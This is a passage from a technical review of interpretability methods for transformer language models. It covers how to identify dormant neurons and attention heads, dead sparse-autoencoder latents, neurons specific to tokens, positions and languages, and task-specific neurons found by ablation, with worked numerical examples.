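| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With τ = 0.1, no neuron is dormant before the rescaling, but C and D both are afterwards, even though the rescaling did not alter either of them. In both versions, C contributes over three-quarters of the layer average and D contributes almost nothing. D does not count as dormant at first because its activation is moderate and only its output vector is short.

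Mean magnitude, the dormancy score and firing frequency with a fixed cut-off all fail the rescaling test, while output contribution and loss change on removal pass it. Setting k = −1 reverses the sign of the activation without affecting the model, so a criterion that counts a gated neuron as active whenever the product of its gate and up values is positive depends on an arbitrary sign. The sign of the gate value alone is not arbitrary, because Swish treats positive and negative inputs differently and no compensating change can undo a flip.

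Whether a neuron can be rescaled without changing the block's output depends on the type of block. An ungated ReLU neuron can be rescaled by any positive k, because ReLU(kv) = k ReLU(v). Zeros stay zero, so rescaling does not change the count of exact zeros in OPT. An ungated GELU neuron cannot be rescaled this way, because GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. Activation magnitudes in an ungated GELU block therefore have a fixed scale, but they still don't account for the length of the output vector.

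The test is easy to run on a real model:

1. Draw a random k for each neuron, for instance a power of two between 1/64 and 64. Powers of two avoid rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic.
2. Multiply the neuron's up weights, and its up bias if it has one, by k, and divide its output vector by k.
3. Check that the model's predictions have not changed.
4. Recompute the list of dormant neurons and compare it with the original list.

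The label of any neuron that enters or leaves the list depends on the choice of scale. The problem may be milder in trained models than in the table. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, is smallest when u and w have equal length, so it pulls each neuron towards a particular scale. This may partly explain why the magnitude ranking of Kabakibo and colleagues beat random selection.

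### How an attention head becomes dormant

An attention head must distribute all its attention weight across tokens, even when it has nothing useful to add. Many heads then put that weight on the first token of the text, usually a marker that carries no meaning, which is called an attention sink. A head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by attention. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, point out that the sink token's value vector tends to be very small, so the head outputs almost nothing.

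Suppose an attention head puts 0.95 of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.02, and divides the remaining 0.05 among tokens with value vectors of length 1. The length of its output is at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069. If the first value vector had length 1 instead, the same attention weights would give an output of length at least 0.90.

Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer with a single head. The training text had a vocabulary of 64 tokens, and each token usually determined the probabilities for the next one. After any of three trigger tokens, however, the text repeated the token before the trigger. The head learned this copying, while the feed-forward block learned the ordinary probabilities. The head attended to the preceding token on trigger tokens and to the start marker on all others. Zeroing the attention layer ruined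 the copying but left the other predictions as good as before.

Their explanation is that two tendencies in training reinforce each other. When the head's output would only hurt the prediction, training moves attention weight to the token with the smallest value vector, and once most of the weight is there, it shrinks that vector further. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, which, unlike softmax, lets all of a head's attention weights be zero, the toy model learned the task without forming a sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Miller's proposal for a smaller change with a similar aim, which adds a constant to the softmax denominator. Mamba has no softmax, so this constraint doesn't apply to it, although some of its heads also respond strongly to the opening marker.

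In this account, a head is dormant on particular tokens and may be active on others. Guo and colleagues found that one head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero raised the loss considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. An experimenter who used only Wikipedia would have listed this head as dormant. Guo and colleagues removed heads one at a time, so their results don't show how many a model could lose at once.

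### Which heads can a model do without?

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families and compared six scores. In the formulas, N is the number of tokens, a_i1 is the weight that token i gives to the first token, v_i is the value vector of token i, and o_i is the head's output at token i before multiplication by the output matrix W_O.

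| Score | Formula | Head counts as inactive if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on first token | (1/N) Σ_i a_i1 | above τ |
| Entropy of attention weights | (1/N) Σ_i entropy(a_i) | below τ |
| Length of first value vector | ‖v_1‖ | below τ |
| Average length of value vectors | (1/N) Σ_i ‖v_i‖ | below τ |
| Length of output at last token | ‖o_N‖ | below τ |
| Average length of output | (1/N) Σ_i ‖o_i‖ | below τ |

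Low entropy means that the head concentrates its weight on a few tokens. The researchers also divided each score by its average over the heads in the same layer, for 12 scores in all. For each score, they tried several thresholds, zeroed the heads that met the criterion, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For comparison, they also zeroed random heads.

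When heads were chosen by their attention weight on the first token, an average of 4.6% could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other 11 scores for each model raised this to 12.2%. The comparison favours the second figure because it sets one score against the best of 11, chosen using the same exam that measures success. But a single score, the average length of a head's output vector divided by the layer average, ranked first in eight of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. In one version of OLMo 2, the share of heads that could be zeroed rose from 2.1% to 20.6%. In three models, including the largest, the weight on the first token did slightly better than any alternative.

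The criteria often pick different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each threshold so that about 10% of the model's 1,024 heads counted as inactive. The first-token score shared less than 19% of its roughly 100 selected heads with each of the other scores, except its own layer-normalised version. Two random selections would share about 10%. Even the two most similar scores, a head's output length at the last token and its average output length, had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58.

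We would expect this kind of disagreement from the formula for a head's output. A head that attends to a first token with a long value vector is inactive by its attention weights but active by its output. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 20 tokens, all with value vectors of length 0.03, shows the opposite pattern. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of models that handle sound and images as well as text, found that removing heads with similarly strong sinks could change performance in opposite directions. The sink token can matter even when many of the heads attending to it do not. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites evidence that removing the opening marker can badly harm a model trained to rely on it.

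A head can meet a threshold for inactivity without being inactive in the ordinary sense. To label 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold for first-token weight at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A head that gives 8% of its weight to the first token is hardly using it as a sink, which helps to explain why this criterion did so badly on OLMo 2. The thresholds for normalised output length were more stable, between 0.435 and 0.473 across three datasets, but a head at that level still produces output almost half as long as the average for its layer.

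It is safer to say that a model can answer MMLU questions without these heads than to call them unused, because the model may keep choosing the right option while its predictions of ordinary text get worse. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also selected the heads separately for each input, so the 12.2% is an average over sets that change with the input, and this evidence doesn't justify deleting those heads permanently.

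The length of a head's output before W_O also fails the rescaling test. Multiplying a head's value matrix by k and dividing its part of W_O by k leaves the model unchanged but makes the measured output k times as long. (Heads that share a value matrix must use the same k.) Dividing by the layer average doesn't help, for the same reason as with neurons. Measuring the output after W_O would remove the dependence on scale, and Guo and colleagues define their value vectors that way. A good measure of a head's output must pass the rescaling test, but passing is not enough. Attention weights pass because rescaling the value matrix does not affect them, but they leave out the value vectors.

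### Dead latents in a sparse autoencoder

Latents in a sparse autoencoder can be exactly zero, so the main choice is how long to wait before calling one dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if its largest absolute activation over 10,000 training steps is at most a small constant ε. Each step processes one batch of tokens, so doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens in the window. A report should therefore state the window in tokens and the value of ε. A high recovery rate, meaning that many dead latents become active in the next window, suggests that the window is too short or that training is still reviving latents.

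Scale causes less trouble here than with SwiGLU neurons. In the study, every latent's output direction is reset to length 1 after each training step, so a latent's activation equals the length of what it adds to the reconstruction. The same ε therefore means the same thing for every latent.

The study's results on Llama 3.1 8B show that dead latents are a fault of the autoencoder, not evidence of unused parts in the language model. The study trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on one layer's activations, using two designs. TopK keeps only the k largest latents on each token, while the study's own design, AEN-SAE, adjusts the penalty on each latent based on how active it has been.

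| Active latents per token, roughly | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

The share of dead latents ranged from 39% to 88% across the six cases, although they used the same layer of the same language model and differed only in the autoencoder.

An experiment with artificial data gives even clearer evidence, because every direction in the data was known to be in use. Each data point was a mixture of 16 directions drawn at random from a list of 1,024. When the directions were strongly correlated, a TopK autoencoder with 16 active latents ended training with 97.7% of its latents dead, compared with 40.9% for AEN-SAE at about the same sparsity.

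Latents can die in training for much the same reason as ReLU neurons. Developers usually add an extra loss term or restart dead latents to prevent this. The study's TopK baseline used neither measure, so its 80% or more dead latents is not typical of published autoencoders. The study also attributes some of the remaining dead latents to too little text, since 400 million tokens may not contain enough examples of very rare features.

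A lower share of dead latents does not always mean a better autoencoder. With about 128 active latents on Llama, TopK had twice as many dead latents as AEN-SAE but reproduced 66% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 47% for AEN-SAE.

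## Finding units that respond to particular tokens, phrases or positions

An experimenter can use a list of the tokens on which each neuron was active to find neurons that specialise in one word, position or language, as well as dead neurons. The list shows what a neuron responds to, but not whether the model depends on that neuron.

### Token detectors

Voita and colleagues looked in OPT for neurons that are active whenever one of a few tokens appears and almost never otherwise, whatever the preceding text. Their rule for these token detectors has three steps:

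1. Keep the neurons for which at most five different tokens cover at least 95% of activations.
2. For each remaining neuron, list the tokens on which it is active at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Call the neuron a detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

They leave out the marker that opens each text. The table applies the rule to four invented neurons.

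| Neuron is active on | Covered by top five tokens | Tokens listed in step 2 | Their share of activations | Detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 of 1,000 "weather", 196 of 200 "Weather", 14 other tokens | At least 98.8% | Both forms of "weather" | At least 98.8% | Yes |
| All 100 appearances of each of 40 verbs | 12.5% | Not reached | Not reached | No |
| 300 of 1,000 "bank" | 100% | None | 0% | No |
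| 500 of 500 "Paris", 480 of 4,000 "France" | 100% | "Paris" | 51% | No |

Step 1 excludes the verb neuron because it has too many triggers. Step 2 excludes the "bank" neuron because it responds to the word only when something else is in the context, perhaps a mention of a river. Step 3 excludes the last neuron because, although it detects "Paris" reliably, almost half its activity comes from a token that usually doesn't activate it.

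Rare tokens can pass step 2 by luck. If a neuron is active on 80% of a token's appearances and the token appears only three times in the corpus, the neuron has a 51% chance of being active all three times. For 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, the token must appear about 59 times, with the neuron active every time. Voita and colleagues used just over 5 million tokens for this test, so their lists are less certain for uncommon words than for common ones.

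They found 5,351 detectors in OPT-66b, about 0.2% of its neurons. Most detectors respond to several forms of one word, and the list from step 2 can have more than five entries when the extra forms are rare. One neuron detects eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself". Larger models have more detectors, and different layers specialise in different parts of the vocabulary. In OPT-66b, each layer's detectors cover at most about 1,500 tokens, mostly ones that no earlier layer covers, and all layers together cover over 10,000.

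Voita and colleagues also compared each detector's output vector with the vectors the model uses to score words. For over 80% of detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the detector. A detector for "weather", for instance, raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". They conclude that the model actively removes the current word from the residual stream as it predicts the next one. The comparison leaves out indirect effects, which could be large because most of these detectors are in early layers.

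Voita and colleagues apply the same rule to phrases of three tokens, allowing up to 50 different triggers in step 1 and keeping both 95% limits. The number of these phrases with a detector jumps when models reach 30 billion parameters.

The rule needs exact zeros, so it doesn't carry over directly to GELU or SwiGLU. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a test that avoids setting a threshold for activity. It measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation a that a yes-or-no feature of the token explains:

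score = 1 − [β Var(a | feature present) + (1 − β) Var(a | feature absent)] / Var(a)

β is the share of tokens with the feature. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so it passes the rescaling test. But the score depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on a certain word, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on all other tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the word makes up 1% of tokens, the score is 0.82, but if it makes up 0.1%, the score is 0.45, although the neuron responds to the word in exactly the same way. A single cut-off for all words will therefore miss detectors of rare ones.

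### Positional neurons

Some neurons respond to where a token stands in the text, whatever the token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues ran OPT on passages of T = 2,048 tokens and measured the mutual information between position and activity, which is how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) Σ_i [ f_i ln(f_i / f) + (1 − f_i) ln((1 − f_i) / (1 − f)) ]

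Here f_i is the share of passages in which the neuron is active at position i, f is the average of f_i over all positions, and a term with a factor of zero counts as zero. If the neuron is equally active at every position, I is 0. I reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, when the neuron is always active at half of the positions and never at the other half. Voita and colleagues call a neuron positional if I is above 0.05.

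Suppose a neuron is always active at the first 20 positions and never afterwards. Then f is 20/2,048, or 0.00977. Each of the first 20 positions contributes ln(1/0.00977) = 4.63 to the sum, and each of the other 2,028 contributes −ln(1 − 0.00977) = 0.0098. Dividing the total by 2,048 gives 0.055 nats, so the neuron passes. The table compares this neuron with three others. The last column shows I divided by the total uncertainty about whether the neuron is active, −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f).

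| Neuron | I in nats | Above 0.05? | Share of uncertainty that position removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active only at the first 20 positions | 0.055 | Yes | 100% |
| Active only at the first 10 positions | 0.031 | No | 100% |
| Active only at position 1 | 0.004 | No | 100% |
| Active 20% of the time at the start, rising steadily to 80% at the end | 0.062 | Yes | 9% |

Position completely determines the activity of the first three neurons, but two of them fail because they are active too rarely for I to be large. The last neuron passes even though position is a poor predictor of whether it is active on a given token. An experimenter looking for neurons whose activity depends mainly on position should also report the share in the last column. That share is unreliable for neurons with few activations, so it should require a minimum number of activations.

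The base of the logarithm also affects which neurons pass, and Voita and colleagues don't state theirs. A neuron that is active only at the start must cover at least 18 positions to pass with natural logarithms, but 12 positions are enough with base 2.

Using too few passages can make ordinary neurons look positional, because chance differences between positions always raise I. The expected error is roughly 1/(2S) nats for S passages, so a neuron that activates at random half the time would score about 0.05 on 10 passages and about 0.0005 on 1,000.

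Voita and colleagues compared neuron activity on Wikipedia, mathematics exercises and program code to separate the effect of position from that of content. If a neuron is active over the same range of positions in all three, the words are unlikely to be the cause. The smaller OPT models have many neurons that switch on and off repeatedly along the text. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten such neurons have similar patterns shifted by regular amounts, and together they cover every position. OPT models with 6.7 billion or more parameters have no neurons that switch on and off in this way, and their positional neurons have broader patterns.

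Voita and colleagues also trained 125M-parameter models with and without positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that marks each token's position. Both models developed positional neurons, but only the one with the encoding developed oscillating ones, which emerged between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. A model without oscillating neurons may therefore just have had less training.

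### Neurons that respond to one language

Another way to find specialised neurons is to compare their activity across groups of texts. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, did this for languages, running Llama 2 and other transformers on 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language. For each neuron, p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is positive (in gated blocks, they use the gate value alone). They divide each p_k by the sum over all languages, which gives shares q_k, and compute the entropy:

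H = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

With seven languages, H ranges from 0, when the neuron is active in only one language, to ln 7 ≈ 1.95, when it is equally active in all of them. A neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages scores 0.75. If it were active on 50% of Japanese tokens instead of 2%, it would score 1.05.

Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also require each neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language, because a neuron active on one French token in a million and nothing else would otherwise qualify with zero entropy. In Llama 2 70B, the threshold is 0.515, so a language-specific neuron must be active on more than half of the tokens in a language, which excludes a neuron that detects a single French word.

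The method selected about 23,000 language-specific neurons from the model's 2.29 million, because its rule is to select 1%. English has 836, while each of the other six languages has between 4,980 and 6,154. About 25% of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese are the same. The second layer has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have over 1,000 each. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the rule counts a neuron as specific even when several languages share it, as long as its entropy is low. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

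*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the low count for English comes partly from the criterion. Its method compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values. A neuron whose gate value is always near −0.2 on English and near −0.02 on every other language would separate English perfectly, but the entropy rule would treat it as inactive in every language. The method measures the area shared by two languages' distributions, splits the languages into two groups with as little overlap as possible, and keeps the neuron if even the most similar pair across the groups overlaps very little.

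In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activations of the English neurons this method selected with their average in other languages raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47 nats. Doing the same to the English neurons the entropy rule selected had no measurable effect. Averaged over seven languages, replacing this method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as replacing the entropy rule's. The method also assigned 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese to groups of two or more languages, most often Chinese and Japanese together. The 25% overlap that Tang and colleagues found may therefore understate how much the two languages share, although the models differ.

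The criterion can also select neurons that respond to a script rather than a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied the entropy rule to parallel sentences in many languages, first in their original scripts and then with non-Latin scripts converted to the Latin alphabet. If the selected neurons responded to Hindi as a language, Hindi in Latin letters should select mostly the same ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard overlap between the two versions was usually below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Neurons labelled as specific to Hindi should therefore often be labelled as specific to Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

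Verma and colleagues report that the separation persists in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which handle Hindi in Latin letters better than a small model does. They take this as evidence against the explanation that a small model just doesn't understand such text. However, they converted the text automatically, and people who type Hindi in Latin letters spell it less regularly, so the overlap could be different on ordinary chat messages.

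Language-specific neurons are concentrated in the first and last layers, but the middle layers can also carry information about language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence and compared the result with the average for each language. In the first, eighth and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B, at least 98% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closest to their own language's average. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, used the vector of a single token in BLOOM-560M and found that language became harder to identify in the early and middle layers as training went on. Averaging over a sentence combines evidence from many tokens, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. Information about language may also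 be spread over many neurons in the middle layers, none of them selective enough to pass the entropy test.

The location of these neurons can also depend on later training. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found them mainly in the final layers of instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

Even near-perfect selectivity doesn't show that a neuron controls anything. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons that perfectly separated Arabic prompts from others in an antonym task, but no single neuron that determined the output language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), changing the activations of language-specific neurons improved accuracy on low-resource languages by less than one percentage point. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore selects neurons by the effect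 of intervening on them.

### Universal neurons

The criteria so far require the experimenter to choose a feature in advance. Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for neurons that recur when the same model is trained again from different random starting weights, on the theory that such neurons are more likely to have a clear meaning. They used five versions of GPT2-medium and recorded activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron i in one version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and computed

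excess correlation = average over the four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated direction)

The rotated directions are random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. The best match among 98,304 neurons will be fairly good even by chance, and subtracting the second term corrects for this. If a neuron's best matches average 0.79 among the actual neurons and 0.22 among the rotated directions, the excess is 0.57.

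Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. By this criterion, 1,253 neurons in GPT2-medium were universal, or about 1.3%, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. All versions of a model had the same architecture and training data, so these figures probably overstate how many neurons would recur if either changed.

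Many universal neurons detect a single token, and these are mostly in the first two layers. Others respond to the previous token, to position, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 English letters, at least one universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT2-small models through training and found that universal neurons mostly stayed universal between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, particularly in deeper layers.

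The correlation is undefined for a dead neuron, because its activation never varies, so the experimenter has to remove dead neurons first. The opening marker can also create a high correlation on its own. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 20 on the marker, which is one token in 512, and unrelated activations with a standard deviation of 0.5 on everything else. Their correlation is 0.76. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker, so the correlation is worth recomputing without it.

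### Why labels based on responses can mislead

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, but this can miss most of what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on chess notation, which makes up one token in 100,000, 2 on closing brackets, which make up one in 100, and 0 on all other tokens. In a corpus of 20 million tokens, the 200 strongest activations are all on chess notation, but closing brackets account for 99.5% of the neuron's total activation.

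Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts often occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation. Intervening only within one concept's range reduced unwanted effects on other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, compared with switching off the whole neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups the texts that activate a neuron by meaning and describes each group separately. These descriptions matched the neuron's activations better than a single description did. A simpler precaution is to read examples from every range of activation, including weak activations.

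A narrow corpus can make a neuron look more selective than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined individual coordinates of the final layer of BERT, an older transformer. In one dataset, the sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 looked like song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset, the top sentences were unrelated to song titles but also seemed to share a clear pattern. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that the coordinates in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. It adds that BERT's activation space still contains directions whose meaning holds across datasets. The model may therefore represent a concept consistently even if no single coordinate corresponds to it.

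The label can also change between inputs. In their ten-language test of BLOOMZ-7B, Wang and colleagues also sorted neurons by whether they were active in every version of a question, some versions, only one or none. Almost no neuron kept the same category across all the questions in a task. This test used only the last token of each prompt, while Tang and colleagues averaged over millions of tokens. A neuron can therefore be French-specific on average and still be inactive on many French prompts.

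Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron can mislead readers about the neuron's effect. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the last layers of GPT2-medium whose output vectors directly lower the scores of related tokens, such as years. The neurons that lower the scores of years are active far more often when the next token is a year, so anyone who looked only at their activations would probably conclude that they help the model predict years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they work alongside other neurons that raise the same scores, which keeps the model from becoming too confident.

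## Finding and checking units that a task depends on

To find the units that a task depends on, an experimenter has to intervene on them. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Score every unit by how much the model's performance on the task depends on it.
2. Keep the top fraction, often between 0.1% and 1%.
3. Remove the units that rank near the top for every other task too.
4. Ablate the remaining units while the model does the task, using questions that played no part in the scoring.
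5. Ablate the same units while the model does other tasks.

The units are task-specific if accuracy falls much more on the target task than on the others. Choices at each step can create or hide this pattern.

### Scoring the units

The most direct score for a unit is the accuracy lost when the experimenter ablates it alone. This takes one evaluation per unit, which is feasible for 1,024 attention heads but not for a million neurons. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used fewer evaluations for heads by ablating them in random groups. Suppose only one of eight heads matters. Ablating heads 1, 2, 3 and 4 lowers accuracy, ablating 1, 2, 5 and 6 doesn't, and ablating 1, 3, 5 and 7 does. Only head 3 fits all three results, so three evaluations are enough to find it, instead of one for each of the eight heads. Real measurements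 are noisy and several heads may matter, so Bair and colleagues fit a regression that estimates each head's effect and pushes most of the estimates to zero. On Llama 3.1 8B they usually needed 100 to 200 evaluations.

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to that activation. If the probability changed at a constant rate as the activation fell to zero, this product would equal the drop in probability from zeroing the neuron. One backward pass scores all neurons at once, which takes less computation than zeroing each neuron separately.

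The rate is often far from constant. Suppose the probability of the right answer is σ(3a − 1), where a is the neuron's activation and σ is the logistic function. At a = 2 the probability is 0.993, and zeroing the neuron lowers it to 0.269, a loss of 0.72. But the curve is nearly flat at a = 2 because the probability is already close to 1. The gradient there is 0.02, so multiplying it by the activation gives only 0.04, which makes the neuron look unimportant.

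Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the gradient over m steps between zero and the actual activation â:

score = (â/m) Σ_k F′(kâ/m), for k = 1 to m

F′ is the gradient of the quantity of interest, which here is the probability of the right answer. With 16 steps, the score in the example is 0.69, close to the true loss.

Dai, Dong and colleagues applied this score to feed-forward neurons in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They looked for neurons that help a model complete a factual sentence, such as one about the capital of a country, and kept those that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact. They checked these knowledge neurons by suppressing and amplifying the activations and measuring the change in the right answer's probability. Song, He and colleagues extended the search from facts to whole tasks in *Does Large Language Model Contain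 Task-Specific Neurons?* (2024), using a gradient score that concentrates on special tokens in the prompt.

Later work questioned how much such a score shows. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites evidence that locating a fact by causal tests is not a straightforward guide to where to edit it, and that edits often change other behaviour. The choice of F is another problem. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neuron can raise the probability of right and wrong answers together. For example, a neuron might raise the probability of the right option in a four-option question from 0.20 to 0.36, while raising the total for all four options from 0.50 to 0.90. The right option's share stays at 40%, so the neuron helps the model to answer with an option letter but not to choose the right one.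 The second paper therefore uses the right option's share as F, and averages the scores over three versions of each question with the options in different orders.

They compared their method with that of Dai and colleagues on four language tasks, intervening on 100 neurons chosen using only five examples per task. In Llama 2-7B, intervening on the neurons chosen by the older method lowered accuracy by an average of 12.8% of its original value, while silencing the helpful neurons chosen by the new method lowered it by 42.1%. Intervening on random neurons had almost no effect. The older method was designed to find neurons for single facts, and this comparison does not test how well it does that.

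### Removing the units that every task needs

Onami and colleagues applied the whole procedure to seven models and seven tasks: three legal benchmarks, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons and, as a control, an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy on four of the tasks.

| Task | Original model | Task's own neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
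|---|---|---|---|
| LexEval (Chinese law) | 64.5 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1 | 0.8 | 74.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.8 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| LEXam (Swiss law) | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |

The large gap between the last two columns shows that the score finds influential neurons, but not what the model has lost. Each PIQA question has two options, so a model that had lost only its physical common sense would still get about half of them right by guessing. Getting none right suggests that the model no longer answers in the expected form. Zeroing random neurons tripled the model's LEXam score, which probably also reflects a change in the form of its answers rather than greater knowledge of Swiss law.

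In both Qwen3 models, zeroing the neurons for one task brought nearly every other task close to zero as well. Some neurons were in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks:

| Model | Neurons per task | Shared by all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 |

When Onami and colleagues excluded the neurons shared between tasks from each task's set, zeroing the remaining neurons harmed only that task, in every model. In Qwen3-8B, the shared neurons made up less than 6% of each set, but zeroing them seems to have caused most of the damage to other tasks.

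Removing only the units that all tasks share is a fragile rule, because one unusual task can leave no units to remove. In GPT-OSS-20B, the neurons for PIQA hardly overlapped with those for any other task, so no neuron could be common to all seven, however much the other six shared. A safer rule is to remove every unit that appears in more than half of the tasks' sets, and to report how the results change as this cut-off varies.

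### Neurons grouped by domain

The largest recent test covers 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether tasks that use the same network in the human brain also use the same neurons in a language model. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Many of the tasks have never been tested in brain scans, so the sorting partly rests on what researchers believe each brain network does.

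Every question came in two versions with different answers, such as "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and "The key on the table", which requires "is". Han and colleagues scored each neuron by

score = (activation on original − activation on altered version) × gradient

A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two versions and the model's answer is sensitive to the neuron's activation. This excludes many neurons that support the task in general, because they respond the same way to both versions.

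For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced these neurons' activations with those from the altered version of each question. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
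|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Neurons were never tested on the task used to select them, so the results can't come from neurons that suit only one set of questions. The neurons from other domains are also a demanding control, because they rank just as high for their own tasks. For social reasoning, the difference between the columns was not statistically significant.

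Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap even if the model did no reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically, once by neuron overlap and once by prompt similarity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 is chance, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. They repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2-small, which handles the language tasks but fails the others. There, the analysis separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2-small is hundreds of times smaller than the main models, so size could explain part of the difference.

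The separation weakens as the sets of neurons grow. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling neurons from the top 0.05% did 12.9 times as much damage within their domain as outside it. For the top 5%, the ratio was only 2.6, with falls of 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 outside it. Anyone who claims that neurons are specific to a domain therefore needs to state how many they selected.

### Why heads, blocks and neurons give different answers

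Li and Subramani compared two levels of unit in the same five models, which had about 2 to 4 billion parameters. One analysis used attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the units, and the other used single neurons. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, copying the right name in a sentence, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science questions. They listed the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples and kept those that appeared in at least half of the lists.

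They measured specificity as a gap, in percentage points:

gap = fall from ablating the task's own units − average fall from ablating the other tasks' units

They ran everything with two gradient methods, EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, and RelP, which changes how the gradient passes through certain layers.

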